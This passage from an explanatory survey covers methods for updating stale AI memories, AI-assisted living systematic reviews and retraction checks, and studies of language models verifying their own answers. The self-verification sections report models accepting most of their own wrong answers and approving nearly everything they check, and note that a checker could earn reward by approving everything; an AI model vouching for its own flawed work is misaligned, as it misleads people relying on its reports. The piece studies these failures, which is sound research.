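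When a new conversation arrives, CUPMem extracts the facts that may have changed. It then searches for old entries about those facts and about areas the change might affect. For example, if a user moves house, it checks what it has stored about their commute. A language model decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. When answering a question, the system treats only the surviving entries as current and blocks premises that rely on the others.

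CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. On requests with false premises, the score rose from zero to 78% for conflicts about the same fact and 75% for indirect conflicts, far above Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored 32% and 43% for the same two types of conflict, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. Removing old entries evidently doesn't ensure that a model will use the new ones in its plans. STALE can't measure how many valid memories CUPMem discards.

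In PACMI's main example, a hotel turns out to be full. PACMI then labels the memory that the hotel had rooms "superseded", the claim based on that memory "needs verification", and the decision to book "historical only". It keeps the text of all three. On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors, while the best other method made 29. A method that used a model to overwrite old memories answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had lost the answers.

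The zeros in the table mostly confirm that the program works as designed. Wang and colleagues supplied the links between memories by hand, so PACMI never had to infer them. Every case also had the same chain of three memories, with no later memory that should have stayed valid. Removing the step that spreads doubt along the links raised errors from 3 to 11, a difference that chance could plausibly produce ($p = 0.057$). Errors on the 100 false-premise questions rose much more, from 3 to 50, without a separate step that compares each question's assumptions with the superseded memories.

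TRACE handles the case where an agent leaves a team project and returns with its old notes after four others have gone on changing the plans. It first applies the changes that the team has recorded explicitly, such as a replaced booking. A broad scan then lists later events that might undermine each remaining note, and a second step checks each pair of note and event against the evidence. False alarms in the scan are acceptable because the second step can dismiss them, but the second step never examines a conflict that the scan misses.

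Xiong and colleagues compared TRACE with two crude policies, restoring all the old notes and starting from an empty memory. These are the figures for one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on a test in which the old notes were valid half of the time:

| Policy | Valid items available | Outdated items rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore everything | 50% | 50% | 95.1% |
| Start empty | 0% | 100% | 96.4% |
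| TRACE | 96.0% | 98.8% | 94.3% |

Forgetting everything produced the most correct answers, presumably because the agent could work out most answers without its notes. The test therefore shows that TRACE selects notes well, but not that the selection improved the answers.

TRACE did improve results on a version of STALE's indirect conflicts adapted to returning agents, scoring 52.3% with the same model, compared with 30.0% for the best of the cheaper methods. Without the search for implicit conflicts, its score fell to 26.5%. TRACE had no consistent advantage on a third test, where the updates were explicit, which fits the success of simple overwriting on such updates.

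In a smaller comparison on the adapted STALE conflicts, TRACE scored 58.9% and used about 500,000 tokens per episode, more than twice as many as the simpler methods. CUPMem scored 80.6% and used about 2 million. TRACE also did worse after long absences, scoring 73% after the shortest and 43% after the longest, when the returning agent had the most to catch up on.

### Noticing a change is only half of the repair

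Xu and colleagues use conclusions that a model has to calculate from many records. For example, an assistant might store a list of "important contacts", defined as people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The list can become wrong when someone moves or deletes a meeting, or when the user changes the definition.

Let $m$ be the share of changed conclusions that the system misses, $r$ the share of noticed ones that it then gets right, and $a$ the share of missed ones that are right anyway. The share of changed conclusions that are right after the update is

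$$(1 - m)\,r + m\,a,$$

so going from noticing nothing to noticing everything is worth $r - a$. After a change of definition, the small model Qwen3.5-9B got 6.7% of the affected conclusions right when the system noticed the change and asked it to derive them again. It got 7.5% right when the system noticed nothing. Perfect detection was therefore worth slightly less than nothing. When exact code did the calculation, $r$ rose to 100% and $a$ to 61.8%, and detection was worth 38 points.

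How a system detects changes determines which error it makes. The key on whole sources marks a conclusion as outdated whenever anything new arrives in the same calendar or mailbox. In a busy year, this marks almost every conclusion at every check. It adds computing time more than it reduces correctness, because the system derives each marked conclusion again instead of just suspending it. After ordinary changes to the records, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 90.5% of questions about unchanged conclusions with this key and 72.7% with no key.

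The key on cited records tracks only the records the model cited and closely related ones, such as the rest of a message thread. It catches every change of definition but often misses records that become relevant later. For example, if a fifth clinic opened and its wait rose, the conclusion "every clinic improved" would become false, even though the four rows it was based on had not changed. The key also misses some changes caused by the passage of time, such as a meeting dropping out of the relevant period.

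Noticing that a conclusion is out of date is more useful with a better model, which is more likely to recalculate it correctly. Four open-weight models recalculated at most 25% of the changed conclusions of this kind correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given every relevant record, got 91.8% right, close to the 97.3% for exact code on the same conclusions, but it had to read up to 44,357 tokens each time. An approach that requires less reading is to have the model write a program once for each definition and run it after every change. After ordinary changes to the records, programs by Qwen3.5-9B scored 57 points higher than the model's own recalculations, and exact code scored 83 points higher. For simpler facts, such as the date of a task, the programs often returned a value even when someone had deleted the record, so a system that uses them should first check that the record still exists.

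## Re-running a whole review as new studies appear

Medicine has to keep conclusions up to date on a much larger scale than a table of four clinics. A *systematic review* gathers every study that has tested a question, such as whether a drug prevents nausea, and combines the results. Clinical guidelines are often based on these reviews, and any new study may change a review's answer.

A medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. The procedure, which Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, describe, begins with a protocol that fixes the question and the rules in advance. The team then works through four steps:

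1. *Search:* it looks for possible studies in research databases, often finding tens of thousands of records.
2. *Screening:* it compares each record with the rules, first by title and abstract and then, for promising ones, by full text.
3. *Data extraction:* it copies the results from the studies that remain and assesses how well each study was done.
4. *Pooling:* it combines the results statistically, in what is called a meta-analysis.

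The simplest kind of pooling is an average that gives precise trials more weight. If trial $i$ found an effect $y_i$ with standard error $s_i$ (the typical size of its chance error), then

$$\text{pooled effect} = \frac{\sum_i y_i / s_i^2}{\sum_i 1 / s_i^2}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}}.$$

A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When there is no real effect, chance produces such a result 5% of the time.

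### Living reviews

A dependency record can alert a team when one of its listed trials changes, but it can't list a trial that nobody has published yet, so the team has to repeat the search to find new trials. In a *living review*, the authors repeat the search continually and add new evidence as it appears.

*Toward Living Narrative Reviews* (Fok, Siu and Weld, 2025) cites one analysis in which over 25% of reviews needed an update within two years, and some were out of date on the day they were published. It also cites a study of living reviews on COVID-19, most of which were never updated.

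Language models could reduce the work of updating reviews. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, a model screened titles and abstracts for a living review. The model kept every study that the team ultimately included and saved an estimated 80% of the screening work on updates. Data extraction was harder because studies report complicated results in many formats.

Some updates involve more than adding studies. Fok and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had written surveys in computing, and one said he had to go back to every paper whenever he added a category to his scheme. As with the definition of "improved" in the clinic example, a new category can affect conclusions whose sources haven't changed.

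### otto-SR and the 12 Cochrane reviews

Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and his colleagues built otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen articles, extract data and assess bias. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, two models from the first half of 2025. The developers compared the system with pairs of graduate-level researchers. These are the results in the revised preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*:

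| Measure | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible articles kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible articles rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data points extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

If screening counts as checking, otto-SR had a false rejection rate of 3.3%, compared with 18.3% for people, and their false acceptance rates were almost equal. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research that found errors in about 15% of the data extracted for systematic reviews, most of them minor, so people's 20% error rate in extraction is not so surprising.

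The two comparisons used different standards of correctness. For extraction, the developers had the original reviews' data corrected through blinded adjudication. For screening, they treated the original reviewers' final decisions as correct, so otto-SR was marked wrong if it kept an eligible article that those reviewers had mistakenly excluded.

The developers then used otto-SR to repeat and update a whole issue of 12 reviews from Cochrane, an international network known for its strict methods. The searches returned 146,276 citations. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two people checked every discrepancy. With the verified data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost significance.

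The human check was probably essential. If otto-SR had wrongly accepted 2.1% of these citations, as in the earlier test, it would have passed about 3,000 ineligible articles along with the 114 eligible studies. But checking only discrepancies misses any error that otto-SR and the original authors both made.

The first version of the preprint, from June 2025, made bolder claims. Its abstract, which Price (2025) reprinted in *Research Article (preprint)*, gives the same accuracy figures but calls the performance "superhuman" and doesn't mention human verification. According to that abstract, the whole re-run took two days instead of about 12 work-years. The revised abstract drops both claims, but Cao's May 2026 conference abstract with the same title still makes them. The two days presumably cover only the computing, since people then had to check the output.

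### New trials and old mistakes

The first abstract also reports a median of two studies per review that the original authors had "likely missed". The revised one gives only the totals of 114 and 64. An update also picks up trials that came out after the original search, so the difference of 50 is not a count of oversights.

A team can separate the two by re-running the review twice, first with the original search date as a cutoff and then without it. Suppose a review of booking systems searched for trials in 2021. It found one from 2018, in which waits fell by 4 days, and one from 2019, in which they fell by 1 day, but overlooked one from 2020 with a fall of 4 days. Each has a standard error of 2 days. A larger trial from 2024 found no change, with a standard error of 1 day. (All of these figures are invented.)

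| Trials pooled | Change in wait | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 and 2019, as published | −2.5 days | −5.3 to 0.3 | no |
| With the overlooked 2020 trial | −3.0 days | −5.3 to −0.7 | yes |
| With the new 2024 trial as well | −1.3 days | −2.8 to 0.2 | no |

The published review should have reported a significant fall in 2021, and later evidence weakened that finding. Someone who compares only the first and last rows will conclude that nothing important happened. Extraction errors also need a separate run, using the original trials with corrected numbers, so that their effect isn't confused with that of the added studies.

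### Safeguards in tests of language models

otto-SR's scores come from its own developers, as is common in this field. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies that tested language models on 440 review tasks. The count covers evaluations of models, and leaves out finished reviews that merely used one.

One basic safeguard is to lock the test set before adjusting the model's instructions. Without it, developers may keep rewording the instructions until they suit the test articles, and the score will then overstate how well the model handles new ones. The studies reported this safeguard for only one of the 440 tasks. Other developers may have locked their test sets without mentioning it, but readers can't verify that. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.30 for reporting details of the model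 and 0.12 for reporting information about the protocol. They claimed better performance than a comparator for 65% of the tasks.

A model's training data may also contain the answers to the test, because published reviews list the studies they included. In the Cochrane re-run, this could have helped otto-SR find the 64 studies the original authors included, but not the ones they left out.

Cochrane and three other organisations published a joint statement on the use of AI in reviews in November 2025. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, who co-wrote it, told The New Republic that teams need to validate a tool within the specific review before using it. This test should include repeated runs, since a tool given the same request can select different studies each time. Tahmasebi and colleagues are working on a more general evaluation, CESAR, a Cochrane study that compares several AI methods with one shared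 control group and can add or drop methods without starting again.

### Errors from testing again and again

Even a review that makes no mistakes in searching or extraction can go wrong if its authors test for significance after every update. Suppose a treatment has no effect and the evidence arrives in equal batches. Let $X_i$ be the result of batch $i$, scaled so that chance gives it a standard deviation of 1. After $k$ batches, the test statistic is

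$$Z_k = \frac{X_1 + \dots + X_k}{\sqrt{k}},$$

and the review reports a significant effect if $|Z_k| > 1.96$. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance that at least one of them gives a false positive grows with the number of looks at the data. The statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the standard figures in 1969:

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive | If the tests were independent |
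|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |

The chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be with independent tests, because each update reuses all the earlier data. It still approaches 100% if the updates continue forever.

These figures matter most when someone acts on the first significant result, for example by changing a guideline or ending a trial. A reader who checks the review on one arbitrary date still has a 5% chance of seeing a false positive.

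Sequential methods keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5% by making each test stricter. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. With five looks, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) must fall below 0.016 instead of 0.05, and with ten looks below about 0.011. O'Brien and Fleming's method starts very strict and then relaxes, with thresholds of roughly 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041 for five looks. In the booking example, adding the overlooked trial gave a p-value of 0.009. At the second of five looks, this would pass Pocock's threshold but fail O'Brien and Fleming's.

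Both methods require the number of analyses in advance, which a team running a living review seldom knows. Lan and DeMets solved this by having the team decide beforehand how much of the 5% false-positive risk it may use by the time it has a given share of the data. The team can then analyze the data whenever it likes.

*Trial sequential analysis* applies this idea to reviews. It needs a target for the total amount of data, usually the number of patients $N$ that would be enough to detect an effect of size $\delta$:

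$$N = \frac{4\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - D^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between patients, $\alpha$ the permitted chance of a false positive, $\beta$ the permitted chance of missing a real effect, and $z_p$ the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. $D^2$ is the share of the variation in the pooled result that comes from real differences between trials. To detect a 2-day change in waits with a standard deviation of 20 days, with $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 10%, a review needs about 4,200 patients if $D^2$ is zero, and twice as many if it is one half.

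The method depends on these choices, so readers need to be able to repeat the calculation. In *Lack of reproducibility of trial sequential analyses*, Xing, Wang and colleagues looked at 98 reviews from 2023 and found that only 27 provided enough data to repeat it.

### When a journal retracts a trial

A retraction removes a source, so updating the review needs no new search. If the review lists its trials by identifier, a program can check the list against a database of retractions and repeat only the pooling, without any retracted trials.

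Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, re-ran meta-analyses on a large scale in a study called VITALITY. They started from 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 reviews that had pooled at least one. For 3,902 meta-analyses, they first reproduced the published result to within rounding, which ruled out differences in method. They then removed the retracted trials and pooled the rest in the same way.

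| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

About four in five meta-analyses therefore kept both their direction and their significance without the retracted trials. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of 10 studies as for those of 20 or more. In one review of drugs against nausea after surgery, 19 trials together showed a 36% higher risk of nausea with droperidol than with granisetron. Only three trials remained after the retractions, and they showed no clear difference. Journals had retracted every trial in 5% of the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues identified.

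The percentages don't measure how much harm false data did, because removing any trial can move a small meta-analysis across a threshold. The effect changed direction almost as often when journals had retracted trials for other reasons (8.0%) as when they had retracted them for data problems (8.5%). Earlier results differ on how much removing retracted work matters. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study in which it made no significant difference and another in which it altered more than half of 22 meta-analyses.

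The 68 reviews with the most seriously affected results informed 157 guideline documents. This count is coarse because it includes guidelines that did not use the affected results. One guideline, for example, drew on the nausea review but not on its droperidol comparison, so the retractions gave no reason to change the advice it based on that review.

Few authors correct their reviews after a retraction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that 5% did. In VITALITY, 38% of the reviews came out after the earliest retraction among their trials, so a check before publication could have caught it. The others needed a check after publication. CRESS, a French research centre, describes 50 reviews in leading medical journals, and 74% of them also needed a later check because they predated the retraction. Cochrane's *For authors* page now announces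 new steps for retractions that happen after a review is published. These steps can start only once a journal has retracted a trial, which took a median of 21 months from the trial's publication in VITALITY.

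## When the same model writes the answer and checks it

In the Cochrane re-run, two people checked every discrepancy, whereas self-verification needs no human reviewers. A developer can add it to almost any system with one more request to the model. How many errors it catches depends largely on whether checking an answer involves different work from producing it.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

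Suppose a model has to solve

$$x^3 - 2x - 21 = 0$$

and answers $x = 3$. Finding this takes a formula that few people remember, or a series of guesses. Checking it takes one line, since $27 - 6 - 21 = 0$. A checker that could not have solved the equation can still do this sum, and a slip in the original working has no effect on it.

The advantage depends on the claim being checked. Substitution doesn't test whether 3 is the only real solution. To check that, the checker has to factor out $x - 3$ and show that the remaining factor, $x^2 + 3x + 7$, has no real roots, which is a good part of the work of solving the equation.

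Checking an answer about a medical image is often no easier than producing it. If a model overlooks a faint white patch when counting the patches on a brain scan, the patch is just as faint when the model checks its count. The clinic table falls between these cases, because one row is enough to refute "every clinic improved", but confirming it takes all four comparisons.

### From failed self-correction to constant rechecking

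An influential early paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023), found that models had trouble correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback on where it had gone wrong.

Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. These models check their own work without being asked. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such checks change anything. They collected solutions to mathematics problems from four open-weight reasoning models and had GPT-5 label every step. Steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the solution. In solutions by Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result instead of changing the approach. About 85% to 95% of rechecks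 only confirmed the earlier result.

That percentage is weaker evidence against the rechecks than it looks, because a perfect checker would confirm 95% of a model's intermediate results if 95% of them were right. Judging the rechecks also requires knowing how many errors they missed, which the labels don't show.

Two other results suggest that many rechecks are wasted. The models reflected most on MATH500, which is easier than the competition problems in the same study, so their checks were not concentrated on the problems that needed them. Long and colleagues also built a program that detects when a model starts a recheck, looks up how similar rechecks turned out in the past, and prompts the model to move on if they almost never found an error. The program cut token use by up to 20.3% at about the same accuracy.

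### How often models accept their own wrong answers

In their medical image study, Jin and colleagues directly measured how often six small open-weight models missed errors when each checked its own answers to five sets of questions. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers and rejected about 19% of their right ones. Their balanced accuracy was therefore 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

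Asking a model "is this correct?" can be a weak test. Researchers took answers that Phi-4 had accepted and replaced each with a conflicting answer to the same question. In 63 of the 68 cases where the two answers were "yes" and "no", Phi-4 accepted both.

The 71.0% does not apply to self-verification in general. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. Medical questions often depend on a small detail, such as which side of the body a shadow is on.

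### Separating leniency from favouring one's own errors

A model may accept most of its own wrong answers because it is biased towards them, because it accepts most wrong answers from any source, or because its errors would convince any checker. To distinguish the first explanation from the other two, every model has to judge every other model's errors as well as its own.

Suppose three models each check wrong answers from all three. These acceptance rates are invented.

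| Checker | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| C | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Only Model C favours its own errors, although it accepts a smaller share of them than A or B accepts of theirs. A and B accept C's errors exactly as often as A's, so without favouritism C would be expected to accept 25% of its own errors, but it accepts 50%. Model A accepts 75% of its own errors, but it is lenient with every model's errors. Model B accepts its own errors more often than A's or C's, but this doesn't show favouritism, because A and C also accept B's errors most often.

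Jin and colleagues did this with six models and 20,394 wrong answers, which makes 122,364 verdicts. The prompt never revealed which model had written an answer. They then fitted the equation

$$\log \frac{P(\text{accept})}{1 - P(\text{accept})} = a_v + b_g + d + s_v\,[v = g] + u,$$

where $a_v$ is the leniency of checker $v$, $b_g$ is how convincing the errors of generator $g$ are, $d$ adjusts for the dataset and $u$ for the individual question and answer. The bracket is 1 when checker and generator are the same model and 0 otherwise, so $s_v$ captures only what remains once leniency and convincingness are accounted for. The *odds* of acceptance are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, and $e^{s_v}$ is the factor by which they rise when the error is the checker's own. For model C in the invented table, the odds rise from 1:3 to 1:1, a factor of 3.

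| Model | Own wrong answers accepted | Factor for own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 |

All six models are more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models, and chance can't plausibly explain any of the six factors. With a factor of 2.32, a checker that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would accept about 70% of its own. With a factor of 8.53, it would accept about 90%. The models rank differently in the middle and last columns. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepts the most errors, largely because it accepts nearly everything it checks.

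A further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers suggests that part of the explanation is that models accept their own answers more often, whether right or wrong. On average, a model accepted its own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than comparable ones from other models, and its own right answers 10.5 points more often. The difference of 7.1 points is specific to errors. It came mostly from three of the six models, and with 1,200 answers the test was too small to establish it for any single model.

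### The same mistake on a second attempt

Hiding the proposed answer keeps it from swaying the checker, but a model often repeats its own mistake. Jin and colleagues had the models retry, from scratch, questions they had got wrong. In 79.0% of cases the new answer was the same as the old error or compatible with it. A checker that solved the problem again and compared the two answers would miss all of these errors. By a stricter count, only 8.3% of 1,503 second attempts were right.

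The checker might also be making too little use of the image. To test this, the researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset and reran the check. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones, so changing the image barely separated right acceptances from wrong ones. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the image, because a similar image may well show the same disease. In another test, neither marking the relevant part of the image nor cropping the image to it measurably improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

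In the case of the brain scan with the faint patch, the models looked at the right place in the right image, without having seen the answer, and still repeated the mistake.

### Five rounds of correction

Many systems send the checker's verdict back to the generator so it can revise its answer. In the experiment, this loop ran for five rounds, and the generator received the verdict and a short explanation each time. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right.

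Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop introduced more errors than it corrected. The instructions may have contributed, because they tell the generator to reconsider and provide "a corrected answer" even when the verdict is that the previous answer was correct.

### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues' repair, MirageCheck, uses the same model throughout but replaces the question "is this correct?" with one that the image can settle. It rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted. Suppose the question is what a liver scan shows, and the model has answered "one cyst" and accepted its answer. (The example is invented.)

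1. *A rival answer.* In a fresh context, the model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. This time it says "two cysts".
2. *Contrast.* The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would decide between them, such as "How many separate round dark areas does the liver contain?"
3. *Measure.* In another fresh context, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It writes down what it observes, and the program stores the observation.
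4. *Bind.* The model sees the stored observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports. If that is "one cyst", the acceptance stands. Otherwise the program revokes it.

The rival answer has no vote. It may be wrong too, but it shows which detail to look at. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, SGV, also has the model describe the image before it sees the proposed answer, but without a rival answer to tell it what to look for. These are averages over the six models, and the false rejection rates follow from the other two columns:

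| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-verification | 71% | 19% | 55.2% |
| SGV | 59% | 26% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 36% | 59.8% |

MirageCheck accepts 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than SGV. Another set of averages in the same paper gives a reduction of 19.4 points, so the exact size is uncertain.

Part of the improvement comes from rejecting more answers of every kind, including almost twice as many right ones as plain self-verification does. But rejection alone can't explain the last column. Suppose a checker accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and then revokes a random share $r$ of its acceptances. Its balanced accuracy becomes

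$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r)(t - f),$$

which falls as $r$ rises, as long as the checker was better than chance to begin with. MirageCheck's balanced accuracy rose, so it must revoke wrong acceptances more often than right ones.

MirageCheck's steps also seem to depend on each other. On a subset of one dataset, removing the contrast step raised the false acceptance rate from 53% to 72%, and removing the measuring step raised it to 69%. Letting the model see the two answers while it measured raised it by 3 points. Extra computing does not explain the gain. MirageCheck takes about nine requests per answer, and on two datasets a majority vote over nine plain verdicts accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. That comparison covers only the 1,103 of 2,400 cases in which all the methods returned a verdict.

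In the five-round loop, MirageCheck cut the share of initially wrong answers that the checker accepted at least once from 88% to 43%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start, so MirageCheck kept the loop from doing damage but did not make it a way to find right answers. For MedGemma, the model with the strongest bias towards its own errors, false acceptances in the loop rose on three of the five datasets.

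### Comparing a self-check with the model's own probabilities

Self-verification has a better chance with text, but there a system can also score an answer with little extra computation. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the system can use these probabilities without querying the model again. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared this approach with self-verification on multiple-choice questions. It used two scores, one that averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and one that adds them up. For self-verification, the system shows the model the answer selected by the average score, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability that the model would reply "True".

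The table gives the chance that each score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
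| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

On the science questions, the self-check gave the best ranking for three of the five models. If Qwen-7B answers only when it is confident and must get no more than 10% of those answers wrong, it can answer 46% of the questions using the self-check, 33% using the summed score and 1% using the average.

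On TruthfulQA, the summed score beat the self-check for all five models, and it needs no second request. TinyLlama's 0.36 is worse than guessing, so the model tended to be surer of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Phalod's suggested explanation, which fits the medical results, is that a model can notice a slip in its reasoning but will endorse a misconception it has absorbed. The two tests also differ in other ways, so this remains a conjecture.

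The failures on ARC have a simpler explanation. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model knew too little about the subject to check their answers. They got about 28% of the questions right, little better than picking one of four options at random.

### Frontier models checking their own proofs

Much larger models do better, even on much harder problems. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 recent olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right.

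The researchers then had 29 models mark the same steps. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 70.6% because it approved most of the steps, including about 56% of the wrong ones, as calculated from its published scores. The same calculation gives 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Like the medical models, the weak checkers failed by calling nearly everything correct. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures describe the state of the art in 2025.

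The three generators also served as checkers, so each judged its own solutions as well as the others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's. It also missed more errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. This resembles the bias in the medical study, but GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini may therefore be like model B in the invented table, whose errors are hard for every checker to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 found errors more easily in its own solutions than in those of the two stronger models, so the bias towards a model's own work evidently does not hold for every model and task.

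Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking was easier than solving. For each solution, they compared the share of steps that the model had got right with the share that it later judged correctly. The second was higher on most problems, which they take as grounds for optimism. The comparison sets a low bar, though. A checker that approves every step judges exactly as many steps correctly as the generator got right. If the generator gets a share $s$ of the steps right, a checker beats that score whenever

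$$(1 - s)(1 - \text{false acceptance rate}) > s \times \text{false rejection rate}.$$

If half of the steps are wrong, a checker that catches 20% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct steps passes this test, though few people would rely on it.

### Why stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. To keep the comparison fair, they measured missed errors only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar in all three subjects and for nearly all the checkers.

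The reason appears to be the kind of errors the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make simple arithmetic mistakes, which a checker can spot without understanding the problem. A strong model may overlook a case at the start and then reason correctly from there, so each step the checker sees follows from the one before. When a separate model read the solutions, it found fewer surface errors in those from stronger generators.

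A checker's own ability to solve problems also affects how well it checks. Checkers often work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are checking, without being told to. On harder problems, their own solutions are wrong more often, which leads them to reject right answers that disagree with them. In one group of hard problems, 39% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own solution.

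When a developer replaces a model that checks its own answers with a better one, the checker improves, but so does the generator, and the remaining errors are more convincing. The system's false acceptance rate can therefore stay the same or even rise while its answers get better, so the developer has to measure the rate again for the new model.

### Training a model to check itself

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that training a model to solve problems doesn't reliably teach it to check solutions. They trained two versions of each of three sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems. One version earned a reward for each right answer. The other produced answers too, but earned a reward only for judging correctly whether an answer was right. The researchers gave it equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge,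 since a model that sees mostly right ones can earn a high reward by approving everything.

| Model size | Checking: before training | Checking: trained to solve | Checking: trained to check | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

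Surprisingly, the last two columns show that models trained only to check answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote much shorter solutions, and the largest used only about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better-targeted checks during the reasoning, which fits the finding that most spontaneous rechecks only confirm the existing answer.

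The paper's summary makes the checking results look clearer than they are. The gap between the two kinds of training shrinks from 16 percentage points for the smallest model to less than one for the largest, so it may not exist for models as large as the ones people use. The scores also come from models judging another model's solutions. For models judging their own solutions, the researchers chart an improvement for the smallest model.

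When the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's own verdicts influenced a vote among its answers, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three of four tests and did not change on the other. With the untrained model, the same procedure made little difference on three tests and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on one. This does not quite overturn the 2023 result, because training on problems with known answers had already supplied the outside information that Huang and colleagues found missing.

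### When self-verification helps

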